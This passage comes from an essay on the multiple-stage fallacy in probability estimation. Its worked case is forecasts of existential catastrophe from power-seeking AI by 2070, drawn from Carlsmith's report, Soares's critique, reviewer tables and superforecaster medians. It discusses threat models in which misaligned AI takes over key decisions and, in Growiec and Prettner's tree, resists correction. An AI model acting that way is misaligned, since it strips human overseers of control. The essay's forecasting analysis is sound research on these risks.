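Carlsmith used his example of the lottery, the lightning and the shark to show that some arguments are more conjunctive than others, regardless of how they are worded. Where stages share a cause, he wanted forecasters to make that cause a separate premise. If Trump's chance of winning the nomination depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should have asked that directly, while allowing for the chance that he would win without being one.

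The source of a prediction can also connect its stages. A chief executive's specific plan for a company is more likely to come true than the same plan from a stranger, because the executive can carry it out. Carlsmith added that if a prediction says you will win the lottery just before New Year's Day, and you do, you should take the rest of it much more seriously.

Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive by nature and others aren't. He thought survival belonged among the conjunctive ones, and that Carlsmith had treated it as a set of alternatives. The wording of the lists can't settle this. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that any event can be written as a list of requirements or as a list of alternatives, and that ten requirements at 99% each don't make an outcome unlikely. (They give about 90%.)

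The leakage on each side gives a better indication. Nobody can meet the fate in Carlsmith's silly example without winning the lottery, so that list has no leakage. His six premises have little. He allowed a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which a premise is false, which implies roughly a 1% to 2% chance of catastrophe when at least one premise is false. Even under his looser limit, that such cases make up no more than half of the risk, the chance would be only about 5%. The corresponding figure for Soares's three conditions was 30% in the worked example. Soares would presumably put it much lower, but he would have to argue for that, because his conditions help humanity survive, while Carlsmith's premises are mostly necessary parts of this kind of catastrophe.

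Low leakage shows that the stages are required, but they may not be separate uncertainties. Carlsmith said that nearly any story of AI catastrophe implies three of his premises: a trillion dollars of damage, the total disempowerment of humanity, and that disempowerment being a catastrophe. A stage can be required and still be almost certain once the earlier ones have happened, as Soares thinks several of these are. So the estimator also has to ask how much doubt remains about each stage, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

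The number of times humanity has to succeed also matters. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* treats catastrophe from any single AGI project as a chain of four conditions. The system has to have goals that give it a reason to take over (35%), its makers have to fail to align it (25%), it has to gain access to the outside world (75%), and it has to be powerful enough to win (80%). Multiplying these gives a 5.25% risk for the first project, and a much more pessimistic set of figures gives 45%. But to survive, humanity has to break this chain for every AGI that anyone ever builds, and the post's overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe is about 25%. Five or six independent projects at 5.25% would give roughly the same total. The post predicts far more projects than that, but with linked outcomes and a risk that falls as people gain experience.

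The same mixture appears in the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. Any one of the four is enough for survival, so they multiply the chances that each fails. But in one of the stories, people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, and Cappelen and colleagues argue that this would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years because small risks build up. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with a 95% chance of lasting the 49 years from Carlsmith's first estimate to 2070. Over a longer period, survival can therefore require a long run of successes, even if any one of several safeguards could secure it over a shorter period.

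## Reconciling the two chains when they do not add up to one

When an estimator builds a chain for each outcome, the two products rarely add up to 100%. This isn't always a mistake. The commuter's chains correctly give 72% for catching her train and 16% for missing it. The total is only 88% because neither chain covers the other 12 in every 100 mornings.

### What each product measures

If the stages on a list together guarantee the outcome, the product is a lower bound on the outcome's probability. If the outcome can't happen unless every stage does, the product is an upper bound. When both are true, the product equals the outcome's probability. When neither is true, the product is not a bound, and the estimator has to allow for leakage before comparing it with anything.

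Carlsmith's six premises together imply a catastrophe, because the last premise is that the loss of power would be catastrophic. His 5% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. Any chain can be made to give a lower bound by adding the outcome itself as the last stage. Soares introduced his three conditions as things humanity needs to survive. If humanity does need all three, the product of their probabilities is an upper bound on the probability of survival.

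Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Which totals are coherent depends on the kind of bound on each side:

| Product for catastrophe (c) | Product for survival (s) | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Lower bound | c + s is at most 100% |
| Upper bound | Upper bound | c + s is at least 100% |
| Exact | Exact | c + s is exactly 100% |
| Lower bound | Upper bound | Any total is possible; catastrophe is at least c and at least 100% − s |
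| Upper bound | Lower bound | Any total is possible; catastrophe is at most c and at most 100% − s |

Nau (1981), in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, explains coherence through betting, following Bruno de Finetti. A bookmaker posts a price for each bet and must buy or sell at that price. The prices are incoherent if a customer can combine bets to win money whatever happens. Suppose the bookmaker charges 5 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is a catastrophe, and 22.5 cents for one that pays a dollar if humanity survives. A customer can buy both for 27.5 cents and be certain to collect a dollar. But if each ticket pays only when every stage on its list happens, the customer might collect nothing, and the same two prices are coherent.

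### Comparing 5% with 22.5%

Soares made up the 22.5% for illustration in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, so nobody has endorsed this pair of numbers. But one person could easily arrive at both by filling in the two lists with moderate figures.

The two products don't contradict each other if they are read as bounds, as Carlsmith and Soares described them. Carlsmith's product implies that the risk of catastrophe is at least 5%, and Soares's implies that it is at least 77.5%. Someone who accepts both lists and all the figures should therefore put the risk at 77.5% or more, and the 5% bound adds no information.

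The two chains conflict because Carlsmith also claims that his premises miss only a percentage point or two of risk. That caps the risk at about 7%, while Soares's chain puts it at 77.5% or more if humanity needs all three of his conditions. Carlsmith denied that it does. If he is right, 22.5% is only the probability of one favourable combination of circumstances. If that combination guarantees survival, 5% is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe and 22.5% is a lower bound on the probability of survival. The risk of catastrophe could then be anywhere from 5% to 77.5%, and the two chains can't narrow that range. De Finetti proved a general result of this kind, which Nau restates. Coherent prices for some bets confine the price of a further bet to a range, and every price within that range is also coherent.

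### Repairing the total with a formula

If the estimator meant each product as her best estimate of the outcome, she has 72.5 percentage points left over. Three simple formulas for eliminating them give very different answers. The last column applies the same formulas to someone who writes 50% for every step, and so gets 1.6% from six stages of catastrophe and 12.5% from three conditions for survival.

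| Rule | Risk of catastrophe from 5% and 22.5% | Risk if every stage is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Scale both products up in proportion until they total 100% | 18% | 11% |
| Average 5% and 77.5% in log odds | 30% | 25% |
| Average 5% and 77.5% directly | 41% | 45% |

Proportional scaling keeps the ratio between the products, so survival gets 4.5 of the missing percentage points for every one given to catastrophe. The direct average gives each outcome half of those points. Averaging in log odds means converting each probability to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. A probability of 5% is odds of 0.053, and 77.5% is odds of 3.44. The square root of their product is 0.43, or a probability of 30%.

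Each rule can be justified, but only with assumptions that we can't get from the two chains. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, look for the coherent probabilities closest to an incoherent set, and the answer depends on how they measure distance. One measure leads to the average in log odds. Swapping the two arguments of the same formula leads to the direct average, which is the best estimate when each number is a frequency observed in an equal number of separate trials. That condition isn't met here, because nobody has observed repeated trials of the years up to 2070.

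Hess and Levine also describe a theorem by Predd and colleagues that gives a reason to adjust estimates that don't add up to one. Suppose a forecaster's penalty for each number she states is the squared difference between that number and what happens (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). With 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, her total penalty is 0.95 if there is a catastrophe and 0.60 if there isn't. Switching to 41% and 59% lowers these penalties to 0.69 and 0.34. By the theorem, an incoherent forecaster can always improve in this way, under any penalty that rewards honest answers. But the theorem doesn't single out 41%, because under the squared penalty any risk between 31% and 54% does better than the original pair whatever happens, and a different penalty would give a different range.

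The last column shows a bigger problem with all three rules. A person who knows nothing about AI and writes 50% nine times will put the risk at 11%, 25% or 45%, depending on the rule. These figures are not far from the ones the rules give for 5% and 22.5%. None of the rules removes the effect of having six stages on one side and three on the other.

### Lindley, Tversky and Brown's proposal

Statisticians and psychologists worked on this problem long before anyone studied it in AI. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) compares the estimator to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit the laws of geometry. The surveyor keeps the measurements and improves all of them by using the fact that the true values must fit together.

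They imagine a fallible subject who states probabilities and a coherent investigator who interprets them. Both can be the same person, first answering quickly and later sitting down with pencil and paper. The investigator can do one of two things:

- Estimate what the subject really believes. This "internal" approach assumes that the subject has coherent probabilities underneath and that stating them introduces errors.
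- Form a view about the event itself. This "external" approach treats the subject's statements as evidence, and the investigator also has to judge how good a forecaster the subject is.

In their example, the subject gives 60% to an event and 30% to its complement. If the errors in the two statements are independent and equally large in log odds, and the investigator has little prior idea of what the subject believes, the internal answer is the average in log odds, or 65%. The external answer is 77% for an investigator who starts at 50% and thinks the subject is a fairly good forecaster. This is higher than the 60% and 70% implied by the subject's two statements because a good forecaster is more likely to give such answers when the event is going to happen.

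The proposal also adjusts firmer judgments less. Lindley and colleagues asked a subject for a range around each of his probabilities and used the widths to decide how much each figure should change. On the ordinary probability scale, a figure with a range twice as wide as another's is adjusted by four times as much. If the estimator's range for the survival product is twice as wide as her range for the catastrophe product, four fifths of the missing 72.5 points go to survival and the risk of catastrophe comes out at 19.5%. If the catastrophe range is twice as wide instead, the risk comes out at 63%.

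Two of the method's assumptions fit the AI case badly. The basic model assumes the subject's errors are as likely to raise a figure as to lower it, but the complaint about long lists is that they lower every product. Averaging in log odds would cancel that bias if it lowered both products equally on that scale, but a list of six stages will usually lower its product more than a list of three will.

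The method also treats the whole discrepancy as error. That was reasonable for the man who gave Lindley and colleagues the ranges. They had asked him how likely he was to die of cancer, heart disease, a stroke, any other natural cause, or an unnatural one, and his answers added up to 83%. The five categories covered every possible death, so the missing 17 points had to be a mistake. But two chains don't cover every possible future. Some or all of the 72.5 points may belong to futures the estimator has never considered, and if she uses a formula to divide up the points, she won't have to think about those futures.

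Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, accept that a set of judgments can be made coherent in indefinitely many ways, so coherence alone can't determine which repair to use. They describe an American defence official estimating how many Soviet soldiers were in Eastern Europe. He could multiply the size of the Soviet army by the fraction stationed there, update a thorough count from the previous year, or scale up from one well-studied part of Poland. The methods gave quite different answers. To choose between them, he would need to judge how reliable each figure was, for instance by considering how far it would probably shift if he thought about it for longer. Brown and Lindley also point out that an analyst who collects only as many judgments as one model requires will never discover an inconsistency, which applies to anyone who builds only one chain.

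### Finding the missing scenarios

A better repair is to ask what happens in the futures that neither chain covers. For the commuter, these are the 12 mornings left out of both chains. She missed the train on eight of them and caught it on four, which brings the totals to 24% for missing it and 76% for catching it. The formulas would have put her chance of catching it at 82%, 79% or 78%. These are all too high because they count at least half of the 12 mornings as ones when she caught the train, and she caught it on only a third of them.

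For AI, the missing futures are those in which at least one of Carlsmith's premises is false and at least one of Soares's conditions fails. In one such future, alignment is hard and researchers are careless, but nobody builds the dangerous systems before 2070. Carlsmith's figures give a 48% chance that at least one of his first two premises is false, so he would count much of the gap as survival. Someone who thinks humanity needs all three conditions must count all of it as catastrophe.

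The estimator can work out where the percentage points belong by drawing a single tree. The branches at each fork cover every possibility, and each path ends in either survival or catastrophe. The tree below applies this to the earlier worked example. Its forks are, in order, whether the systems arrive by 2070 (65%), whether all three conditions hold (22.5%), and whether humanity survives (90% if they hold). The second column changes only the invented chance of survival when at least one condition fails.

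| Path | 30% chance of survival if a condition fails | 93% chance of survival if a condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| The systems don't arrive: survival | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| They arrive, all conditions hold: survival | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| They arrive, all conditions hold: catastrophe | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| They arrive, a condition fails: survival | 15.1% | 46.8% |
| They arrive, a condition fails: catastrophe | 35.3% | 3.5% |
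| **Total risk of catastrophe** | **37%** | **5%** |

To keep Carlsmith's 5% without changing the other figures, the estimator has to believe that humanity would survive 93% of the time even when at least one of the three conditions it supposedly needs is missing. If she finds that plausible, the conditions were never requirements. Otherwise, her 5% is too low, and she should recheck Carlsmith's premises to find which of her figures is too low.

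### Two published frameworks

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a full tree. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it.) It has four questions:

- Does transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrive within a given period? (*p*₁)
- If so, does it take over the most important decisions? (*p*₂)
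- If so, are its goals misaligned with human flourishing? (*p*₃)
- If its goals are good at first, does it resist correction when they later turn out to be wrong or circumstances change? (*p*₄)

Two paths lead to doom, so its probability is a sum:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

The tree also has three benign endings. Transformative AI may not arrive (1 − *p*₁), it may arrive without taking over (*p*₁(1 − *p*₂)), or it may take over with good goals and accept correction (*p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)). The probabilities of all five endings add up to one for any values of *p*₁ to *p*₄. A simple chain of the first three questions leaves out the second path to doom, in which the AI starts out well aligned.

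Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four probabilities, so they made up sets of values that roughly reproduce the overall risks that well-known people have given. Setting all four at 50%, which they call radical agnosticism, gives 19%. If transformative AI is certain to arrive, and the chances are 30% for takeover, 30% for misalignment and 50% for resisting correction, the total is 20%. The two totals are almost the same, although the first assumes only a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives. Readers can therefore infer little about the beliefs behind an estimate of p(doom) from the total alone.

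The 19% also depends on which questions the tree includes. Without the fourth question, someone who answers 50% throughout gets 12.5%. Adding that question, which asks how an apparently good outcome might go wrong, raises the estimated risk by six points even though the estimator has learned nothing new.

A tree can also cover every possibility and still attach the wrong outcome to a path. In this tree, Growiec and Prettner assume that AI poses no existential risk unless it takes over. They acknowledge that they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk should be higher than their tree shows. Splitting the supposedly safe endings again would correct this. With every answer at 50%, the two endings without a takeover have a combined probability of 75%, and a 2% chance of catastrophe in each would add 1.5 percentage points to the total.

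Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, guard against this kind of omission by reserving a term for it. They consider three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity can't recover, and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. Let E be the event that at least one of these happens, C a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part, and Q the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if C happens. Then

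P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

The last term covers permanent losses without any such catastrophe. For example, people might hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Anyone who leaves the term out assumes its probability is zero. Carlsmith's chain has a similar gap. It requires more than a trillion dollars of damage, so it excludes a gradual loss of power that causes less. He thinks nearly every story of catastrophe includes such damage, so he would presumably make the term small, but he would have to give a figure that others could dispute.

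Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into the formula and describe it as a way of accounting for probability, not as an estimate of risk. They also warn against calculating Q by multiplying the chances of avoiding each of the three outcomes. If each chance is 90%, the product is 73%, but Q could be as high as 90% if the outcomes always occur together.

### What a full tree can't correct

Once every possibility has a branch, the probabilities add up to 100% automatically, so checking the total can no longer reveal a mistake, just as with the negated list. Suppose the commuter draws a complete tree, but for her chance of catching the train when the bus is on time, she uses her overall chance of 76% instead of the correct 90%. She gets a 65% chance of catching the train and a 35% chance of missing it. These add up to 100%, but the correct chance of catching it is 76%.

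Someone who updates too little on earlier stages, or who avoids probabilities above 80%, will do the same at every fork of the tree. The mismatch between two separately built chains at least gave her a reason to look for such errors. She should therefore keep the original chains and their figures next to the tree, and note beside each changed number whether she had found a missing scenario or had only adjusted the number to make the total equal one.

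## Comparing the product with a direct overall estimate

A direct estimate is a single probability for the final outcome, with no multiplication. For the commuter, it is how often she catches her train, regardless of whether she catches the bus. She counts the mornings and answers 76%. The probabilities of her two stages multiply to 72%, and the other four percentage points are leakage.

She can count a direct estimate from her 100 mornings. For an event that has never happened, the direct estimate is also a judgment, and it may be less accurate than the product it is supposed to check.

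### Running the comparison

The outcome can happen without all the stages, so an honest product and an honest direct estimate may differ. They may also differ because the estimator's figures for the stages don't fit what she believes about the list as a whole. One extra number separates leakage from inconsistency:

1. Before drawing up a list, define the outcome, with its date and scope, and write down its probability.
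2. Draw up the list. Before giving any stage a figure, write down the probability that every stage on it happens.
3. Estimate the stages one at a time, each assuming the earlier ones, and multiply only when all of them are on paper.
4. Compare the three results. The estimate for the outcome minus the estimate for the whole list is the leakage. The estimate for the whole list should equal the product, because both describe the same event.

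Suppose the museum director had done this before reaching her product of 34%, and had written down 55% for the new wing opening on time and 45% for permission, builders and inspectors all going to plan. The ten points between 55% and 45% are leakage, since the inspectors might find a small fault and still pass the building a week later. The 11 points between 45% and 34% are a contradiction, because both figures are her estimates of the chance that all three steps go to plan.

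To find the source of the discrepancy, she can calculate how high each stage's probability would have to be for the product to reach 45%, with the other two unchanged. Planning permission would need 94% instead of 70%. The builders would need 80% instead of 60%. The inspectors would need 107%, so they can't be the whole explanation. She might find 94% too high for a planning committee, but 80% is what she implied about the builders when asked whether they would be late. If none of the required figures had seemed believable, she should have lowered the 45%.

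For small probabilities, the ratio between two estimates is more informative than the difference. Estimates of 0.4% and 2% are less than two percentage points apart, but the second is five times the first.

### Why the direct estimate has to come first

An estimator who has already seen the product tends to give a direct estimate close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them and adjust too little. In an experiment described in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 survey, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. A product may influence an estimator more than the wheel's plainly irrelevant number did, because it comes from her own figures and she may want to look consistent.

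Open Philanthropy asked several people to review Carlsmith's report, using a form that made this problem likely. Reviewers gave a probability for each premise, then read Carlsmith's six figures and his 5% total before being asked for their own overall probability. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Ben Garfinkel replied that his answers implied 0.4%. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) listed the three premises on which he differed from Carlsmith, kept Carlsmith's figures for the rest, and calculated a total of about 0.5%. Both reviewers derived their totals from the premises, so neither total is an independent estimate to compare with the product.

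Two of Aschenbrenner's figures appear to overlap. He gave 20% for the fifth premise, that humanity permanently loses power, and explained that he was mostly counting losses of power that would be catastrophic. He then gave 50% for the sixth, that the loss of power is a catastrophe. If the fifth premise already leaves out the harmless cases, the sixth should be close to 100%, and his total would be about 1%. He recognized that his views fitted Carlsmith's framework less well at this point, and said he would have given the sixth premise less than 50% if he had counted the milder cases earlier. Multiplying the six figures can't expose this overlap, but asking him for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, before he saw any premises, might have.

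Recording the direct estimate first has a drawback too, because it can anchor the estimates for the stages. Someone who has already written down 5% can adjust six stage estimates until they multiply to about 5%. Kaufman wanted cryonics to work, so before building his model he set the probability above which he would sign up. That stopped him from moving the threshold afterwards, though he could still have shaded the individual estimates. A group can avoid the problem by having half its members, chosen at random, give only a direct estimate while the other half estimate only the stages.

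### Twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report

Carlsmith collected the replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, with a table of each reviewer's probabilities. The products below use the figures in that table.

| Reviewer | Product of the premises | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Soares (three premises) | 77% | More than 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 30% | 30% (35–40% for any AI-caused catastrophe) |
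| Levinstein | 11.4% | 12% |
| Nanda | 9.0% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2.3% | 2% |
| Wallace (no figure for the sixth premise) | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous computer scientist (no figure for the third premise) | Below 0.0005% | Below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Ten of the twelve totals are within a percentage point of the product, and most are the product rounded. This agreement is weak evidence that the reviewers' beliefs were coherent. Lifland, for example, wrote out the multiplication as his answer.

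His second figure, 35–40%, is a direct estimate of the chance of any existential catastrophe brought about by AI, whether or not the six premises hold. The extra five to ten percentage points therefore come from leakage and other kinds of AI catastrophe, and they are compatible with his 30%. They imply a 7% to 14% chance of an AI catastrophe in the worlds where at least one premise is false. Because the two figures differ in scope, the gap between them isn't evidence of a bias in the method.

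Daniel Kokotajlo's direct overall estimate, 65%, is about one and a half times the product of his six figures. He said in the comments that his real view was more pessimistic than those figures implied, for reasons related to the multiple-stage fallacy. The question on the form covered catastrophes in which all six premises are true, but the table labels the column as an overall probability of doom by 2070, so his 65% might include some catastrophes in which at least one premise is false.

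But leakage can't plausibly explain the whole gap. A catastrophe of this kind requires the systems to exist, and Carlsmith thought nearly any such catastrophe would involve his last three premises. The missing 21 points would then have to come from worlds where the systems are feasible but there are no strong incentives to build them, or where safe systems aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones. Kokotajlo's figures give those worlds a probability of 77% × (1 − 90% × 75%), or 25%. To supply the 21 points, 86% of them would have to end in catastrophe, which is hard to believe because they are relatively favourable worlds. So either some of his six figures are too low or 65% is too high. If he kept his 77% for the first premise and raised only the others, each of the remaining five would have to be about 97%, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to avoid writing figures like that.

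Soares also thought his own product was too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he attributed this partly to the fallacy, which he suspected had affected even his quick list of three premises, and partly to catastrophes the list didn't cover.

Both men already believed the fallacy was real, so Garfinkel's experience is stronger evidence. After the reviews came out, he said that the 0.4% had surprised him a little and that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent at the time. He was sympathetic to the idea that having so many premises had pushed his answer down, even if the argument does need many things to be true. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to it too.

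A couple of percent is about five times 0.4%. If one premise were responsible for the difference, it would have to be the third, that safe systems are much harder to build, because multiplying any of Garfinkel's other figures by five would take it past 100%. His figure for the third premise would have to rise from 15% to 74%, which he would hardly accept, since he had named that premise as his main disagreement with Carlsmith. But he could also reach 2% by raising the third, fourth and fifth premises from 15%, 50% and 30% to 26%, 85% and 51%. Only he can judge whether those are small corrections or a different view of the subject. He also wrote in his review that he found it hard to picture a world in which AI had accidentally disempowered humanity, which makes a direct estimate of that outcome unreliable as well.

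Three of the twelve reviewers gave some sign that their direct estimate was higher than their product, and none reported a lower one. This fits the critics' claim, but the evidence is weak. Garfinkel had already seen the answer when he recalled what he would have said beforehand. The other nine may have had gaps in either direction that they didn't notice or mention.

The differences between reviewers are much larger than any of these gaps. In the discussion of his draft, Carlsmith predicted that people who rejected his conclusion would mostly reject his figures for the premises, rather than accept the figures and blame the method. The table supports his prediction. Even without the two lowest rows, the products range from 0.4% to 77%, a factor of almost 200, while the biggest gap anyone reported between a product and a direct estimate was about fivefold.

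### Good Judgment's superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment ran a larger exercise on the same report in 2022 and 2023, under a $231,000 contract with Open Philanthropy. It recruited 21 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range forecasting questions. The recruits first answered the review form separately. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the recruits could challenge one another and other superforecasters added their own estimates. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023.

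Their form had a new question about the multiple-stage fallacy. It explained the worry that a list of premises biases people towards low numbers. It then asked whether the forecaster's product differed significantly from the probability she would have given directly to a catastrophe by 2070 in which all six premises are true, and if so, in which direction.

Good Judgment specified that all six premises are true, so any difference would have to be an inconsistency rather than leakage. But it asked the question near the end of the form, after forecasters had estimated every premise. It asked them to imagine what they would have said, just after telling them the expected direction of the error. A forecaster might report a nonexistent gap to seem alert to bias, or deny a real one to seem consistent.

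Carlsmith gives the question's wording in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), but neither that piece nor his collection of reviews includes a count of the answers. They therefore don't show how many superforecasters thought their products were too low.

The superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises, in order, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. Their median estimate for all six being true was 1%, five times as high. It doesn't follow that superforecasters' direct judgments are five times the products of their estimates for the premises, and Carlsmith presented the difference only as something readers should know about.

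A median is the middle answer, and the person in the middle on one premise may be at the extreme on another. Here are three invented forecasters who all multiply correctly:

| Forecaster | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Cleo | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 4%, but the median of the individual products is 18%, even though nobody has made a mistake. If Cleo had answered 90% for both stages, the medians would multiply to 81%, while the median product would still be 18%.

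Nine of Carlsmith's original reviewers gave figures for all six premises. The medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%, while the median of the nine reviewers' own products is 3.5%. The product of the medians is therefore nearly three times too high, whereas for the superforecasters it was a fifth of the median total. The direction and size of the gap depend on how each person's answers relate to one another, so the only sound comparison is between a forecaster's own product and her own direct estimate.

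Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters broader questions, but the median answers are of limited use as a further check. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, but the deadline is 130 years later than Carlsmith's, and multiplying medians is no more reliable here. The definitions also differ. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that it would be possible by 2070 to build the systems in Carlsmith's first premise, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith accepted that the two answers are technically compatible, but wasn't sure the definitions differed enough to justify the gap.

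### Does 95% seem too confident?

A quicker version of the check is to subtract the product from 1 and ask whether the result seems right. Rob Bensinger did this in his comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he objected to the 95% confidence implied by Carlsmith's 5% estimate. He thought the world looked like one heading for such a catastrophe unless something surprising happened. He argued that if a catastrophe really was coming, a long and careful study should not end up about 94% confident of the opposite, and he suspected a mistake in the method. He asked what evidence would have raised Carlsmith's estimate.

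Bensinger also gave a counterexample. If magenta is one of 17 equally common colours in an urn, a person drawing a ball should be 94% confident that it won't be magenta. Whether 95% confidence that the catastrophe won't happen is too high depends on whether the catastrophe is more like the magenta ball or more like what happens by default. Another commenter thought it was more like the magenta ball, arguing that most events as specific as an AI outmanoeuvring humanity and permanently disempowering it don't happen.

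Carlsmith took the objection seriously and was open to 5% being too low, but said it sometimes seemed too high as well. He didn't think the strangeness of being so sure of humanity's survival was a strong argument by itself, and wanted to look at the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. He said his estimate would rise if, for example, there were a large, established body of experts with models as good as those of climate science, or people with a record of correctly predicting this sort of disaster decades ahead. He also questioned whether his method must give a high number if the catastrophe is really coming. If someone has been wrong in 99 of their last 100 predictions, we should doubt the next one, even if it turns out to be right.

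The test is useful for someone who wrote 5% because it sounded cautious and never noticed what it implied, but it can't show that 95% is wrong. When another commenter asked Bensinger for a direct estimate, he replied that he had no overall probability that felt stable. Instead he gave a short stepwise estimate with no figures for its first two stages. He put the probability of catastrophe above 95% if the first AI systems to match top scientists in two unrelated fields are about as opaque as the language models of 2020, and if nothing has upended the world order by then. He added that both conditions were likely.

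Social pressure can distort direct estimates too. Bensinger described people who privately think the risk is 25% or 70%, worry about sounding like cranks, and look for a way to justify something between 1% and 10%. Carlsmith saw the opposite danger of quoting a high number to be on the safe side. Either habit can distort a single overall figure more easily than six separate ones, each of which needs its own defence.

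### Which number to revise

When the direct estimate is above the product, as in all the cases reported here, the stage estimates could be too low, as the critics say, or the direct estimate could be too high. The laboratory studies of marbles and joint events described earlier found that people overestimate the chance of several things all happening. People who do this would give direct estimates above the product even if every stage estimate were correct. The estimator therefore can't tell from the gap which mistake she has made.

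A forecaster in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft said that good forecasters often break questions down to avoid overestimating the chance that something dramatic will happen. In geopolitics, people who hear of a border clash tend to raise the probability of war too far, and working through the steps from the clash to war usually brings the number down. If the same holds for AI, the direct estimate is too high and the product corrects it.

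In 2016, Kaufman made a more general case for estimating in stages. He argued that people have little to go on when asked for the probability of something large and uncertain, and that listing the steps makes them think about each one. It also helps against the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. His main evidence was the conversion funnel, in which marketers estimate step by step how many visitors to a website will buy something. He said such estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the overall rate directly. Yudkowsky had cited only two failures, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own estimate, and Kaufman thought judging the method would take many more examples.

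The funnel is a favourable example, though. A business can usually look up how many past visitors went from one page to the next, so its conditional probabilities, like the commuter's, come from counts, and it soon learns whether the final figure was right. Nobody has such counts for Carlsmith's premises. The funnel shows that multiplication works well with good inputs, which Yudkowsky never denied.

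So the estimator should rely on whichever estimate she has better evidence for. If she knows how often similar projects open on time but little about planning committees, she should trust the direct estimate and look for a stage to revise. If she has good records for each stage and only a feeling about the whole, she should keep the product. If she has good evidence for neither, as with AI, she can at least work out what each number would have to be to close the gap, and report the range if she can't rule out any of those values.

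The same comparison works on part of a list, where intuition may be more reliable. Kaufman gave the example of someone who puts war at 50%, war with Russia at 50% and war with China at 50%. Unless she expects any war to involve both countries, her 50% for war is too low. He had found a similar fault in the first version of his cryonics estimate. Its many entries for "other" problems added up to a 75% chance of failure for reasons he hadn't named. Each entry had looked modest, and he noticed the total was too high only when he considered them together.

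## Reordering, merging and splitting the stages

Regrouping the stages as Kaufman does can test the estimates because the chain rule gives the same product however the estimator divides or orders the stages. She has to estimate the new conditional probabilities without looking at the old ones. If the product then changes, at least one of her figures is wrong.

### Swapping two stages

For two stages, the test is whether

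P(A) × P(B|A) = P(B) × P(A|B)

Both sides are the probability that A and B both happen. Suppose the museum director wants a sponsor (A) and a famous painting on loan (B) for her opening exhibition. Either could come first, since a sponsor would help to pay for the loan and a famous painting would attract sponsors. She estimates a 50% chance of getting a sponsor and, if she gets one, a 40% chance of getting the painting, so her estimate for getting both is 20%. A few days later she starts with the painting. She estimates a 20% chance of getting it and, if she does, a 60% chance of getting a sponsor, so her estimate for getting both is now 12%.

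To find the faulty figure, she can consider a case that neither order includes, getting the painting without a sponsor. If she has a 20% chance of getting both and only a 20% chance of getting the painting at all, she can never get the painting without a sponsor. But she thinks she would have a 20% chance of getting it with no sponsor, which makes its overall chance 50% × 40% + 50% × 20%, or 30%. Of those 30 percentage points, 20 come from cases with a sponsor, so P(A|B) should be 67%. That is close to the 60% she wrote, so most of the error was in her 20% estimate for the painting.

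She shouldn't read too much into a gap this size. If each of her four figures is off by five points, the first product could be as low as 16% and the second as high as 16%. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that people follow probability theory but look biased because of random noise in their estimates. But its model covers only simple probabilities such as P(A), so she can't use it to predict how much noise to expect in a conditional one.

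A list of six stages has 720 possible orders, but she only needs to swap neighbours. If B and C both come after A, then P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) should equal P(C|A) × P(B|A and C). Each swap requires two new estimates and leaves the others unchanged. Swapping doesn't help when one stage can't happen without the other. For example, a wing can't be finished without planning permission, so the probability of permission given a finished wing is 100%, and the swap only produces a new estimate of the probability that the wing gets finished. Most of Carlsmith's premises depend on earlier ones in this way.

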